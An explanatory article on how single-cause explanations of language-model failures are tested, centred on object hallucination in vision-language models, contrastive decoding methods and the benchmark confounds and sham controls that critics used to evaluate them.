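# Single-cause explanations of AI model failures and the mitigation methods built on them

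## What a causal story does in a mitigation paper

A single-cause explanation of an AI failure, also called a monocausal failure hypothesis, is a claim that one factor is the main reason a model goes wrong. Such explanations are common in research on language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models state falsehoods, comply with requests they were trained to refuse, repeat social stereotypes and describe things that are not in a photograph. A paper on one of these failures usually opens with an explanation of why it happens. It then presents a mitigation method, which is a change to the model's data, training, inputs or decoding (the procedure that turns its computations into text) meant to make the failure rarer, along with results showing that the failure did become rarer. Those results support the method far better than they support the explanation, though readers may be tempted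 to take them as support for both.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the text so far is "On the table are a knife and a", and the only possible next tokens are "fork", "spoon" and "cup", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Sampling draws a token at random with those probabilities, so about one text in three continues with "spoon" or "cup". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "fork". Some mitigation methods change only the logits and leave the model as it is. Contrastive decoding, for example, subtracts the logits of a deliberately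 impaired run from those of the normal run.

A model turns its input into logits through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers passed between layers are its internal activations. Researchers can record these numbers or overwrite them mid-run to see what changes. The model also mixes information across tokens, in proportions called attention weights. A weight of 0.3 on an earlier token means that three tenths of the mixture at that point comes from that token, but it doesn't show whether the final answer depended on it.

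A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A separate component typically converts each image into a sequence of vectors, which the model processes much like text tokens. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare different models, or one model before and after a change.

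### Explanation, heuristic and the four links

An engineer can work from a hunch without believing it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the philosophical version of this attitude, constructive empiricism, which holds that one may accept a theory as useful without believing that it describes the hidden mechanism. A heuristic of this kind helps a researcher choose what to try next, and it succeeds if the attempt works. A single-cause explanation, which says that one factor is the main reason for a failure, also implies that other ways of reducing that factor should help and that a model without it should mostly not fail.

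A causal story can mislead when a paper's wording does not show whether it is speculation or explanation. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that machine-learning papers often present speculation as explanation, and that readers then trust it because it appears in a scientific paper. They did not object to speculation itself. They praised the 2014 paper on dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, for keeping its long speculation about a likeness to sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation". Steinhardt also listed sentences from his own papers that failed the same standard. The essay was a contribution to a workshop debate and predates the present generation of chatbots, but the distinction applies unchanged to newer papers.

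A causal story in a mitigation paper needs four links to hold:

1. The factor is present in the model.
2. The factor produces the failure.
3. The method changes the factor.
4. The gain comes from that change.

A benchmark gain alone doesn't show that the factor blamed for a failure is present in the model, that it causes the failure, that the method reduces it, or that reducing it produced the gain. For example, a method for vision-language models could improve the score just by making image descriptions shorter, because a description that names fewer objects has fewer chances to name one that is absent. The score would then improve even if none of those four claims were true.

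Lipton and Steinhardt describe a case in which gains were credited to the wrong cause. Several papers had attributed improvements in language modelling to new network designs. Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom showed that the improvements came from more careful tuning of training settings, and that with equal tuning a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best. Researchers usually guard against this mistake with an ablation, removing one component of a method at a time and measuring how much performance drops. Ablations help, though Lipton and Steinhardt call them neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. If the gain disappears when a component is removed, the component matters, but it may not matter for the reason its inventors gave.

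### Why a gain does not identify a cause

A method that helps does not prove that the proposed cause, C, is correct, because the method might help for some other reason. A reader tempted to reason that "if the cause is C, the method helps; the method helps; so the cause is C" would be committing the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

The gain is some evidence that C is the cause. Its strength depends on how likely the gain would have been if C were not the cause. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on C and expects a gain with probability 0.9 if C is the cause and 0.6 if it is not. After the reader sees the gain, the odds are 0.9 to 0.6, which puts the probability of C at 60 per cent, up from 50. Even this increase is probably too large, because researchers rarely publish a mitigation method that failed, so a published paper will contain a gain almost regardless of which explanation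 is true.

An explanation is underdetermined when the available results fit at least one rival explanation equally well. The philosopher Kyle Stanford's encyclopedia entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with a correlation between violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games might cause the aggression, aggressive children might seek out such games, or neglect at home might lead to both. The correlation alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

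In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, the classic source for the idea, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and the rest of the theory, so a failed prediction does not by itself show which of them is wrong. In a mitigation paper, the auxiliary assumptions include that the benchmark measures the failure in question and that the method changes the model as intended. If a method meant to reduce C has no effect on the failure, C may therefore still be the cause, because the method may not have reduced it.

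Taken to its limit, this line of thought would make every explanation as good as any other. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that people who argue this way confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable, and he cited Duhem himself in support. Laudan's reply seems right here. A rival explanation counts against a paper only when it is specific and plausible, predicts the same results, and nobody has ruled it out.

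Rival explanations are easy to find in deep learning because, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, a behaviour may come from single neurons, interactions between layers, the training data or the course of training. Even experiments on a network's internals can fail to rule them out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks and looked for the algorithm each one used. It considered only two candidates and, by strict causal criteria, found perfect implementations of both in the same network.

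Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that make causal claims about the insides of models. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its claim would follow. Five treated a good score on some validation measure as causal support, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so their counts don't measure how common these practices are. One of the ten is an example of what can go wrong. The researchers altered a model's activations along the direction that supposedly carried a certain feature, and the behaviour changed as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to it produced the same change.

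### Selective corrections, threshold shifts and sham controls

Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast. The owner buys a filter with a special mesh that, according to the packaging, blocks toast particles but lets smoke from a fire through, and the false alarms stop.

If the packaging is accurate, the filter is a selective correction, a change that acts on wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone. But the mesh may thin all smoke equally, so that neither toast nor a small fire reaches the trigger level. That would be a threshold shift, a change that moves all answers in one direction, whether right or wrong, without distinguishing them any better. False alarms would fall in both cases, so the owner would have to test the alarm with a small fire to find out which change the filter makes.

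A sham control keeps a method's side effects but removes the ingredient credited with its benefit. Here it would be the same plastic frame fitted with ordinary gauze. If the gauze stops the false alarms equally well, the special mesh was not the reason they stopped. The sham does not show whether real fires still set off the alarm, so a careful buyer would want that tested too.

Threshold shifts are familiar from medicine. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes for students, describes a classifier that estimates the probability of cancer and reports a positive when the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed cancers and more false alarms, though the classifier has learned nothing new. Hanada also warns that accuracy can be misleading. If 99 per cent of the people tested are healthy, a program that always answers "no cancer" is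 99 per cent accurate. By the same arithmetic, if one answer is usually correct on a benchmark, any method that pushes the model towards that answer will tend to raise its score.

### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

A case from the image classifiers of the 2010s shows what a direct test of a causal story looks like. It concerns slow training rather than a chatbot's mistakes, but the story had the same form.

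Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, started from the observation that each layer of a network takes its input from the layers before it. Training changes all the layers at once, so every layer has to learn from inputs whose distribution keeps moving. They named this internal covariate shift and blamed it for slowing training down. Their remedy works on small batches of training examples. For each activation *x* it subtracts the batch mean μ and divides by the batch standard deviation σ, then applies a scale γ and an offset β that the network learns:

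y = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

Adding batch normalisation to an image classifier cut the training steps it needed to reach 72.2 per cent accuracy from 31 million to 13.3 million. Another variant needed 2.1 million, but it also had a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times higher and six other changes.

The evidence for the explanation itself was thin. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit over time. The inputs drifted without normalisation and were much steadier with it. This is evidence, from a single unit, that the drift exists and that normalisation reduces it. It does not show that the drift slows training, or that steadier inputs account for the speed-up.

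Three years later Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, reintroduced the shift. They trained a standard image network in three versions: plain, with batch normalisation, and with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise had a non-zero mean and a distribution that changed at every training step, so each layer's inputs were less stable than in the plain network. This in effect removed the stability but kept everything else that batch normalisation does. If steady inputs were the reason for the benefit, the noisy network should have lost it. But it trained almost as well as the normalised network and much better than the plain one. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

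A defender could reply that the mean and spread of the inputs are the wrong thing to measure. This reply is possible because, as Lipton and Steinhardt had noticed, Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to quantify the change in distribution. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a second definition, closer to the original intuition. They measured how much a layer's planned update would change after the earlier layers had updated. By that measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as plain ones, and often more. Someone could still propose a third definition, as Duhem would have expected, but would need an argument that batch normalisation reduces shift under that definition.

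Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that batch normalisation smooths the relation between a network's parameters and its error, so training can safely use a higher learning rate. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, attributed the benefit mainly to the higher learning rate itself. When they trained a normalised 110-layer network at the very low learning rate that the unnormalised version needed, its advantage in test accuracy disappeared. The two explanations are compatible, and neither relies on internal covariate shift.

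By then other researchers had built on the original story. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and offers a new method for removing the same shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that the shift does not seem to be a valid explanation, but adds in its inventors' defence that thousands of equally vague claims appear in the technical literature every year. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents the shift as the problem deep networks have without batch normalisation. Hanada teaches it too, but notes in a footnote that the reason batch normalisation helps "is still debated".

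## Object hallucination and the subtraction of language priors

Vision-language models sometimes state that an image contains an object when it does not. This error is called object hallucination, though some papers also use the term for denying an object that is there. A common explanation is the language prior, which is the output a model would predict from text patterns alone. Text often mentions a fork after "a plate with a knife and a", so the model may write "fork" whether or not the image contains one.

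Under this explanation, if a second run of the model could show what the prior contributes to an answer, subtracting that contribution would leave the part that comes from the image. Researchers have built a family of decoding methods on this idea since 2023.

### From a black banana to a formula

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), Leng, Zhang and colleagues attributed object hallucination to the language prior and to statistical bias in the training images, where some objects are very frequent or often appear together. In their main illustration, they added increasing amounts of random noise to a picture of a black banana, and the model gave "black" less probability and "yellow" and "green" more. Adding noise to photographs from COCO, a widely used collection with labelled objects, also made models more often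 hallucinate frequent objects and objects that tend to appear near a dining table.

A model relies on language priors when an image is unclear. This does not show that those priors also cause errors on clear photographs, the errors that Leng and colleagues' method is meant to fix. They relied on earlier studies for that claim.

Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model twice for every token, once normally and once with an impaired input. It then combines the two logits of each candidate token *y*:

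z_new(y) = (1 + a) · z_normal(y) − a · z_impaired(y)

The number *a*, usually 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. Suppose a photograph shows a knife and a spoon but no fork. The normal run gives "fork" a logit of 2.0 and "spoon" 1.8, so greedy decoding would write "fork". The impaired run gives "fork" 2.5 and "spoon" 1.0. With *a* = 1, the new scores are 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 for "fork" and 2 × 1.8 − 1.0 = 2.6 for "spoon", so the model writes "spoon".

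The subtraction works here because the impaired run favours the wrong word more than the normal run does. For a right word *r* and a wrong word *w*, the lead of *r* over *w* changes by

a · {[z_normal(r) − z_normal(w)] − [z_impaired(r) − z_impaired(w)]}

The subtraction helps the right word whenever the impaired run favors it over the wrong word less strongly than the normal run does. The formula has no term for language priors. If the impaired run were just vaguer and rated both words equally, the subtraction would widen the lead of whichever word the normal run favored. "Fork" would stay ahead in the example, but where the right word already leads, sampling would choose it more often.

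The methods differ mainly in how they impair the second run. VCD adds noise to the image in many small steps. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which puts a misleading role in front of the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector", and leaves the image unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that such prefixes made a model hallucinate more, and argued that they do so by strengthening statistical bias and language priors. Their formula subtracts a multiple of the disturbed logits without first scaling up the normal ones. Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves both image and prompt unchanged but, after the early layers, keeps only the few image tokens that received the least attention. According to *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin,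 Si and Wang, 2025), the reasoning behind SID is that disturbing the whole input adds so much noise that the impaired run no longer produces useful hallucinations.

*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) describes other related methods, including M3ID, which removes the image altogether, and HALC, which compares different crops of it. The computer-vision conference CVPR named the paper by Leng and colleagues a highlight in 2024.

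### The plausibility constraint

Subtraction has an awkward side effect. A nonsensical token can end up with a high score simply because the impaired run rates it even lower than the normal run does. VCD, ICD and SID therefore share a second component, the adaptive plausibility constraint, which Leng and colleagues took from earlier work on text-only models. It keeps a token only if the normal run gives it at least a fraction β of the probability of the most probable token:

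p_normal(y) ≥ β · max p_normal

All other tokens get probability zero. β is usually 0.1. The constraint uses only the normal run, so it has nothing to do with noise, misleading prompts or language priors.

The constraint can still change a model's answers a great deal. It removes any answer that is less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Yin and colleagues give the example of the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?", to which the correct answer was "No". The model gave "No" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "Yes" 8.8 per cent, so sampling would produce the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. Because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, the constraint removes "Yes" and the model always answers correctly. On any yes/no question, the constraint removes the less probable answer when its probability is below one eleventh.

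Leng and colleagues knew that the constraint often leaves a single candidate, and described this as protection against the side effects of subtraction. But their baseline was direct sampling without the constraint. Their main comparison therefore added subtraction and the constraint together, and either could have produced a gain.

### What POPE and CHAIR measure

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about an object in the image, and half are about an absent one. In the *random* setting, the absent objects are chosen at random; in the *popular* setting, they are frequent objects; and in the *adversarial* setting, they are objects that often appear with those in the image. The full benchmark has 27,000 questions on images from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA.

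CHAIR instead scores free-form descriptions by comparing the objects a caption mentions with the image's labels. CHAIR-S is the share of captions that contain at least one hallucinated object, and CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. Lower is better for both.

POPE accuracy weights wrong "No" and wrong "Yes" answers equally, so it can rise even when a model affirms more absent objects. This happened in Leng and colleagues' original VCD results for LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023, on COCO's adversarial questions. VCD raised the model's accuracy from 79.0 to 80.9 per cent and its recall, the share of present objects that it affirmed, from 72.8 to 83.3 per cent. Its precision, the share of its "Yes" answers that were correct, fell from 83.1 to 79.5 per cent. These figures imply that the model's rate of hallucination, in the narrow sense of affirming absent objects,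 rose from about 15 to about 22 per cent.

Leng and colleagues interpreted the higher recall as a better ability to detect objects. Their results for another model, InstructBLIP, differed. Its precision on COCO's random questions rose from 81.7 to 88.6 per cent while its recall hardly changed, and a tendency to say "Yes" cannot alone explain that.

### Two sham controls for a yes/no benchmark

Yin and colleagues removed the sampling problem by using greedy decoding both with and without the subtraction. The effect on accuracy then depended on whether the model had been answering "Yes" too rarely or too often. On COCO's random questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" only 39.2 per cent of the time, although half the correct answers are "Yes". VCD raised that share to 46.4 per cent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On GQA's adversarial questions, the model already answered "Yes" 54.0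 per cent of the time. VCD raised that share to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

They also looked at the impaired runs by themselves and found that the answers were mostly "No". On COCO's random questions, the model given a noisy image answered "Yes" only 28.2 per cent of the time, and SID's impaired run only 23.6 per cent. The method is meant to subtract hallucinated objects, so the impaired runs should have been full of them. Subtracting a run that leans towards "No" instead pushes the result towards "Yes", whatever is in the picture.

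To see how far such a push could go on its own, they built two methods that have no means of correcting a hallucination. The first added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. Both are sham controls, because they keep a side effect of contrastive decoding and leave out the contrast. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, accuracy came out as follows, with the share of "Yes" answers in brackets:

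| Greedy decoding with | COCO random | COCO adversarial | GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 87.1 (39.2) | 83.6 (42.6) | 80.9 (54.0) |
| VCD | 88.6 (46.4) | 81.9 (53.1) | 78.0 (63.3) |
| SID | 87.9 (42.4) | 82.3 (47.9) | 79.9 (57.8) |
| prompt asking for "Yes" | 87.6 (40.2) | 83.7 (44.0) | 80.5 (55.9) |
| close calls set to "Yes" | 89.6 (44.2) | 83.6 (50.1) | 76.4 (65.9) |

The sham methods match the real ones on COCO's random questions, and one sham beats both real methods. The shams also lose accuracy on GQA's adversarial questions, as the real methods do. This pattern is consistent with a threshold shift. A jailbreak defence can have a similar effect by making a model refuse more requests of every kind.

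A third control returned to sampling and applied the plausibility constraint without subtraction. On GQA's adversarial questions, this raised accuracy from 75.1 to 76.3 per cent, compared with 76.4 for VCD, 76.3 for SID and 75.8 for ICD. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains, but this is too strong for COCO's random questions, where the constraint raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.4 per cent and VCD raised it to 87.8. The rest of VCD's gain fits their other explanation, since the model answers "No" too often in this setting.

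The shams show that a model can get these scores without any contrast. The contrast may still reach the same score by correcting answers to a different set of questions, and for a better reason. Ruling that out requires looking at individual answers.

### Whether the subtraction acts on hallucinations

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined 9,000 POPE questions on COCO images, again with the smaller LLaVA-1.5. They measured each answer by its margin, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". When *a* = 1, the subtraction shifts the margin by the normal run's value minus the impaired run's value.

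They then took all the questions the model answered "Yes". About 260 of these answers were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. A selective correction would push the hallucinated answers towards "No" and leave the correct ones alone. Their selectivity score is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated "Yes" receives a stronger push towards "No", or a weaker push towards "Yes", than a randomly chosen correct one. A shift unrelated to hallucination would score 0.5.

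| Method | Selectivity | Mean shift, hallucinated "Yes" | Mean shift, correct "Yes" | Hallucinations pushed further towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's score is indistinguishable from chance. It pushed nearly every hallucinated answer further towards "Yes", and it pushed the correct ones about equally hard. SID separates the two groups to some extent, but only because it pushes hallucinated answers towards "Yes" less strongly than correct ones. ICD pushes in the right direction on average, but its average push of 0.17 will seldom overturn the median margin of 3.16, which corresponds to odds of about 24 to 1 for "Yes".

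The paper's abstract describes the correction as unrelated to hallucination at every layer. This is fair for VCD but overstates the result for ICD and SID, whose confidence intervals exclude 0.5. These two methods show a weak relation. Whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in their shifts at any layer.

A low selectivity score could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect a selective shift. Bendre and colleagues checked this with an oracle, an artificial shift designed to be selective. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations whether the object was present. The oracle pushed an answer towards "No" in proportion to the probe's estimate that the object was absent. It scored between 0.885 and 0.889 on the same test. They then mixed ever smaller amounts of a selective shift into each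 method's own shift until the test no longer detected it. The smallest detectable amount was between 9 and 24 times smaller than the typical size of the methods' own shifts, so the test would have detected a strong selective effect.

The oracle also shows that the model contains the information needed for a selective correction. From the eighth layer onwards, probes could detect whether an object was present. But the impaired runs contain much of this information too, and subtraction cancels whatever the two runs share. This explanation fits ICD best, because its impaired run receives the intact image and a probe on that run detects the object's presence almost perfectly. The signal is clearly weaker in the impaired runs of VCD and SID, so some of it should survive the subtraction.

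The last experiment on these questions replaced the shift with one constant for every question, which carries no information about any particular image. The best constant, about +0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.9 per cent, compared with 85.5 for greedy decoding, 85.0 for VCD and ICD, and 85.9 for SID. Bendre and colleagues chose that constant on the same questions they scored, which slightly inflates its accuracy. To reduce this bias, they also tried setting the constant to each method's own average shift. This lowered ICD's accuracy by 0.1 points but raised VCD's from 85.0 to 86.5 per cent and SID's from 85.9 to 86.4, so for VCD and SID, the part of the shift that varied from image to image made the answers less accurate.

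### Captions, greedy decoding and random noise

A yes/no benchmark might be an unfair place to judge a method designed for descriptions. Bendre and colleagues therefore had three models describe 500 COCO images. The CHAIR-S scores, the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object, were:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
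| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models, and it was also best on CHAIR-I. On the two newer models, sampling with only the constraint did much better than both contrastive methods, which include the same constraint. For those models, the subtraction seems to have undone part of the constraint's benefit. The comparison doesn't include ICD, although the paper's introduction extends the conclusion to it.

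Both critical papers say the constraint turns sampling into greedy decoding, which is roughly right for yes/no answers but less so for captions. Bendre and colleagues measured the overlap in distinct tokens between sampled and greedy answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For LLaVA-1.5, the overlap was 0.34 without the constraint and 0.41 at the usual β of 0.1, and it approached 1 only as β did. At the usual setting, the constraint cuts off unlikely words, which is apparently enough to remove many hallucinated objects.

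They also replaced the subtraction with random noise of the same mean and spread, keeping the constraint. On LLaVA-1.5, noise scored 51.4 on CHAIR-S when it replaced VCD's subtraction, compared with 57.2 for VCD itself, and 51.5 when it replaced SID's, compared with 51.8 for SID. Random numbers should not make captions more accurate, so the noise probably beat the constraint alone, which scored 53.4, by chance. Other gaps of about two points could also be chance, including greedy decoding's lead over SID on this model. VCD scored almost six points worse than noise, which is harder to attribute to chance.

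One of the paper's arguments is weaker than it looks because it counts only the hallucinated objects that ended up in the captions. Every method had raised the scores of more of these objects than it had lowered, but the count leaves out the words that the subtraction successfully suppressed. An appendix largely avoids this problem by repeating the analysis with the ten leading candidates at every step. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, the subtraction moved the scores of most real and most hallucinated objects in the same direction. The clear exception was SID on LLaVA-1.5, which raised the scores of 59 per cent of the real objects and lowered those of 61 per cent of the hallucinated ones, as SID's inventors intended.

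The study has limits that affect how far its conclusion generalises. The layer-by-layer analysis, the oracle check and the constant all concern one model and one benchmark, and the noise test used the same model. CHAIR covers only COCO's eighty object categories, so it does not count hallucinated objects outside that list. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested InstructBLIP, the model on which VCD's original gains looked least like a shift towards "Yes".

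### Later tests and a partial defence

The inventors of VCD, ICD and SID appear not to have published a reply to the critique by Yin and colleagues. Others kept using contrastive decoding. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) appeared five months after the critique and compared a new variant with regular decoding and VCD, using sampled outputs. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still credits recent studies with demonstrating that contrastive decoding works against object hallucination. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) cites the critique but keeps a contrast term, and computes the effect of the instruction separately.

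The best evidence for the defence comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, who agree that POPE and CHAIR cannot isolate the effect of the subtraction. They built a multiple-choice test from 2,000 COCO images, in which each question offers both present and absent objects as answers. This format removes the bias towards "Yes". They also read the logits before the plausibility constraint applies. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the subtraction favoured the objects that were present in 41.6 per cent of questions for VCD, 93.6 per cent for ICD and 74.7 per cent for SID. Accuracy was 71.1 per cent without subtraction, 69.2 per cent with VCD, 77.5 per cent with ICD and 81.5 per cent with SID.

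So VCD also fails this test, while ICD and SID pass it on this model. But on the larger InstructBLIP, ICD favoured the right object in only 5.6 per cent of the questions with one correct answer, and accuracy dropped from 21.8 to 12.8 per cent. On the same model, it favoured the right objects in 86 per cent of the questions with several correct answers. SID favoured the right objects in most questions on all four models.

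These results refute the broadest version of the criticism, that the subtraction never carries information about what is in the image. They support the language-prior explanation less strongly, because the formula above makes the right object more likely relative to the wrong one whenever the impaired run is worse at telling them apart, whatever the reason. The accuracy figures also appear to come from sampled answers. If the impaired run is nearly indifferent between the options, the formula roughly doubles the differences between the normal logits, which makes sampling less random. Some of the improvement may therefore come from sampling that is closer to greedy decoding, the same confound described earlier.

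Shin (2026), in *BTS*, tested arguably the purest form of the subtraction. He removed the image instead of blurring it, so the second run had only text, and compared the results with greedy decoding. On COCO's adversarial questions, this raised the accuracy of the smaller LLaVA-1.5 from 83.6 to 84.5 per cent, correcting 38 of 2,400 answers and spoiling 16. Wrong "Yes" answers fell from 141 to 125, so the gain did not come from a shift towards "Yes". Subtracting a noisy-image run lowered accuracy to 80.7 per cent and raised wrong "Yes" answers to 220. Shin used a different noise level from VCD's and does not present this run as a reproduction of it.

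The small gain did not extend to captions. Subtracting the model's output without the image did not significantly change CHAIR-S, and it worsened CHAIR-I from 25.7 to 28.2 per cent. On LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model, every yes/no answer that changed went from "No" to "Yes", and Shin warns against treating that model's higher accuracy as evidence of fewer hallucinations.

### Why a failed method does not refute its cause

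Yin and colleagues also offer an explanation that goes beyond their experiments. In an appendix, they show a picture in which LLaVA-1.5 counts four uncut fruits. As noise increases, its answer drops to three, then two, then zero. They infer that noise hides parts of the image rather than bringing out a language prior, and they attribute VCD's failure to a flaw in its underlying assumption. They argue that hallucinations often arise because a model cannot connect a concept such as "uncut" with what is in the picture.

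The fruit picture is some evidence about what noise does, but it is only one picture, and the task was counting. The failure of VCD adds little to the case against the language-prior explanation, because the prediction that subtraction would reduce hallucination also depended on auxiliary assumptions of the kind Duhem described. These were that the impaired run expresses the prior and that subtracting logits removes the prior without much other damage.

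The experiments point most directly to a problem with the impaired run. Yin and colleagues found that it denied objects when it was supposed to invent them, and Bendre and colleagues found that it still carried much of the information about what was in the picture. If the method never isolated the language prior, it never tested whether the prior causes hallucination. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the subtraction but attributes the problem to handmade distortions such as noise. It trains the impaired run on real hallucinated answers instead.

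Even if a better impaired run made the method work, the cause could remain uncertain, because that run might favour the wrong objects for another reason, such as the statistical bias that Leng and colleagues also named. To test whether language priors cause object hallucination, experiments would need to vary the prior itself and count the resulting errors.

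## Whether language priors cause object hallucination

A test of the language-prior explanation has to separate the prior from the image. For a yes/no question this is possible because the margin between "Yes" and "No" splits into two parts:

margin with the image = margin without the image + change made by the image

The first term on the right measures the prior. Suppose a photograph shows a small fork, the question alone gives a margin of −1.0, and the image adds only 0.6. The model answers "No" with a margin of −0.4. It would have answered correctly if the prior had been −0.5, or if the fork had been clearer and the image had added 1.2, so both terms contributed to the error. To call the prior the main reason for hallucination, researchers need to show that errors depend on it more than on what the model takes from the image.

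### Blaming the decoder by elimination

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether object hallucinations come from the vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, or the language decoder, which writes the answer. They collected the POPE questions about COCO photographs that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested the model's vision encoder, CLIP, on the same images without the decoder. CLIP has a matching text encoder, so it can score how well an image fits a phrase such as "A photo of a fork". These scores correctly indicated whether the object was present in 83.0 per cent of the cases. They concluded that the encoder detects the objects and that hallucinations come mainly from the decoder's language priors.

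The 83 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that always answered "present" would have scored almost as well. CLIP's precision of 83.7 per cent and recall of 98.3 per cent imply that the object was present in about 82 per cent of these cases. In the remaining cases, where LLaVA-1.5 had affirmed an absent object, the same figures imply that CLIP rejected the object only about 15 per cent of the time. A stricter cut-off for the similarity score might have improved that, but the test as run does not rule out the encoder as a source of invented objects. The test also shows that most of the errors were missed objects, which the familiar explanation, that the word "knife" makes a model expect a fork, does not account for.

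An argument by elimination works only if it considers every possible cause. A connector sits between the encoder and the decoder. In LLaVA-1.5, it is a small network that converts the image vectors into a form the decoder can process. Ren and colleagues did not test it, so information that CLIP had captured could have been lost there. Bendre and colleagues used probes to detect an object's presence inside the same model's decoder, which suggests that much of the information gets through. But even if the fault is in the decoder, it may not be a language prior, because the decoder could be making poor use of weak visual evidence.

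Their second experiment compared the model's output when given both image and text with its output when given only the text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)], is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence between the two outputs averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the image changed the output less when the model was wrong. Weak visual evidence would produce this pattern as readily as a strong language prior. An appendix defines hallucination as a response that is almost independent of the image, which comes close to making the conclusion true by definition. Under that definition, a model that mistakes part of a toilet for a sink is not hallucinating, because its answer depends on the image.

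Ren and colleagues also treat the success of their decoding method, NoLan, as support for the explanation. NoLan subtracts the text-only logits from the normal ones, and its stronger version subtracts more when the two outputs are more alike. It raised accuracy on POPE by up to 8.4 points over a sampling baseline. With the stronger version, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.1, 85.8 and 83.8 per cent on COCO's random, popular and adversarial questions. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.1, 84.8 and 83.6 per cent for the same model with plain greedy decoding. NoLan also cut the entropy of the output on POPE, a measure of its randomness, from 0.65 to 0.38. Most of the gain could therefore come from less random answers.

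### Missed objects and invented objects

Si and colleagues reject a common cause. They distinguish omissions, in which a model denies a present object, from fabrications, in which it affirms an absent one. Using greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, they found that visual contrastive decoding reduced omissions but increased fabrications. Accuracy on the adversarial questions fell by 4.3 points.

This result is stronger evidence against the method than against a common cause, because shifting the threshold towards "Yes" would make one error more common and the other less common even if the same faulty process caused both.

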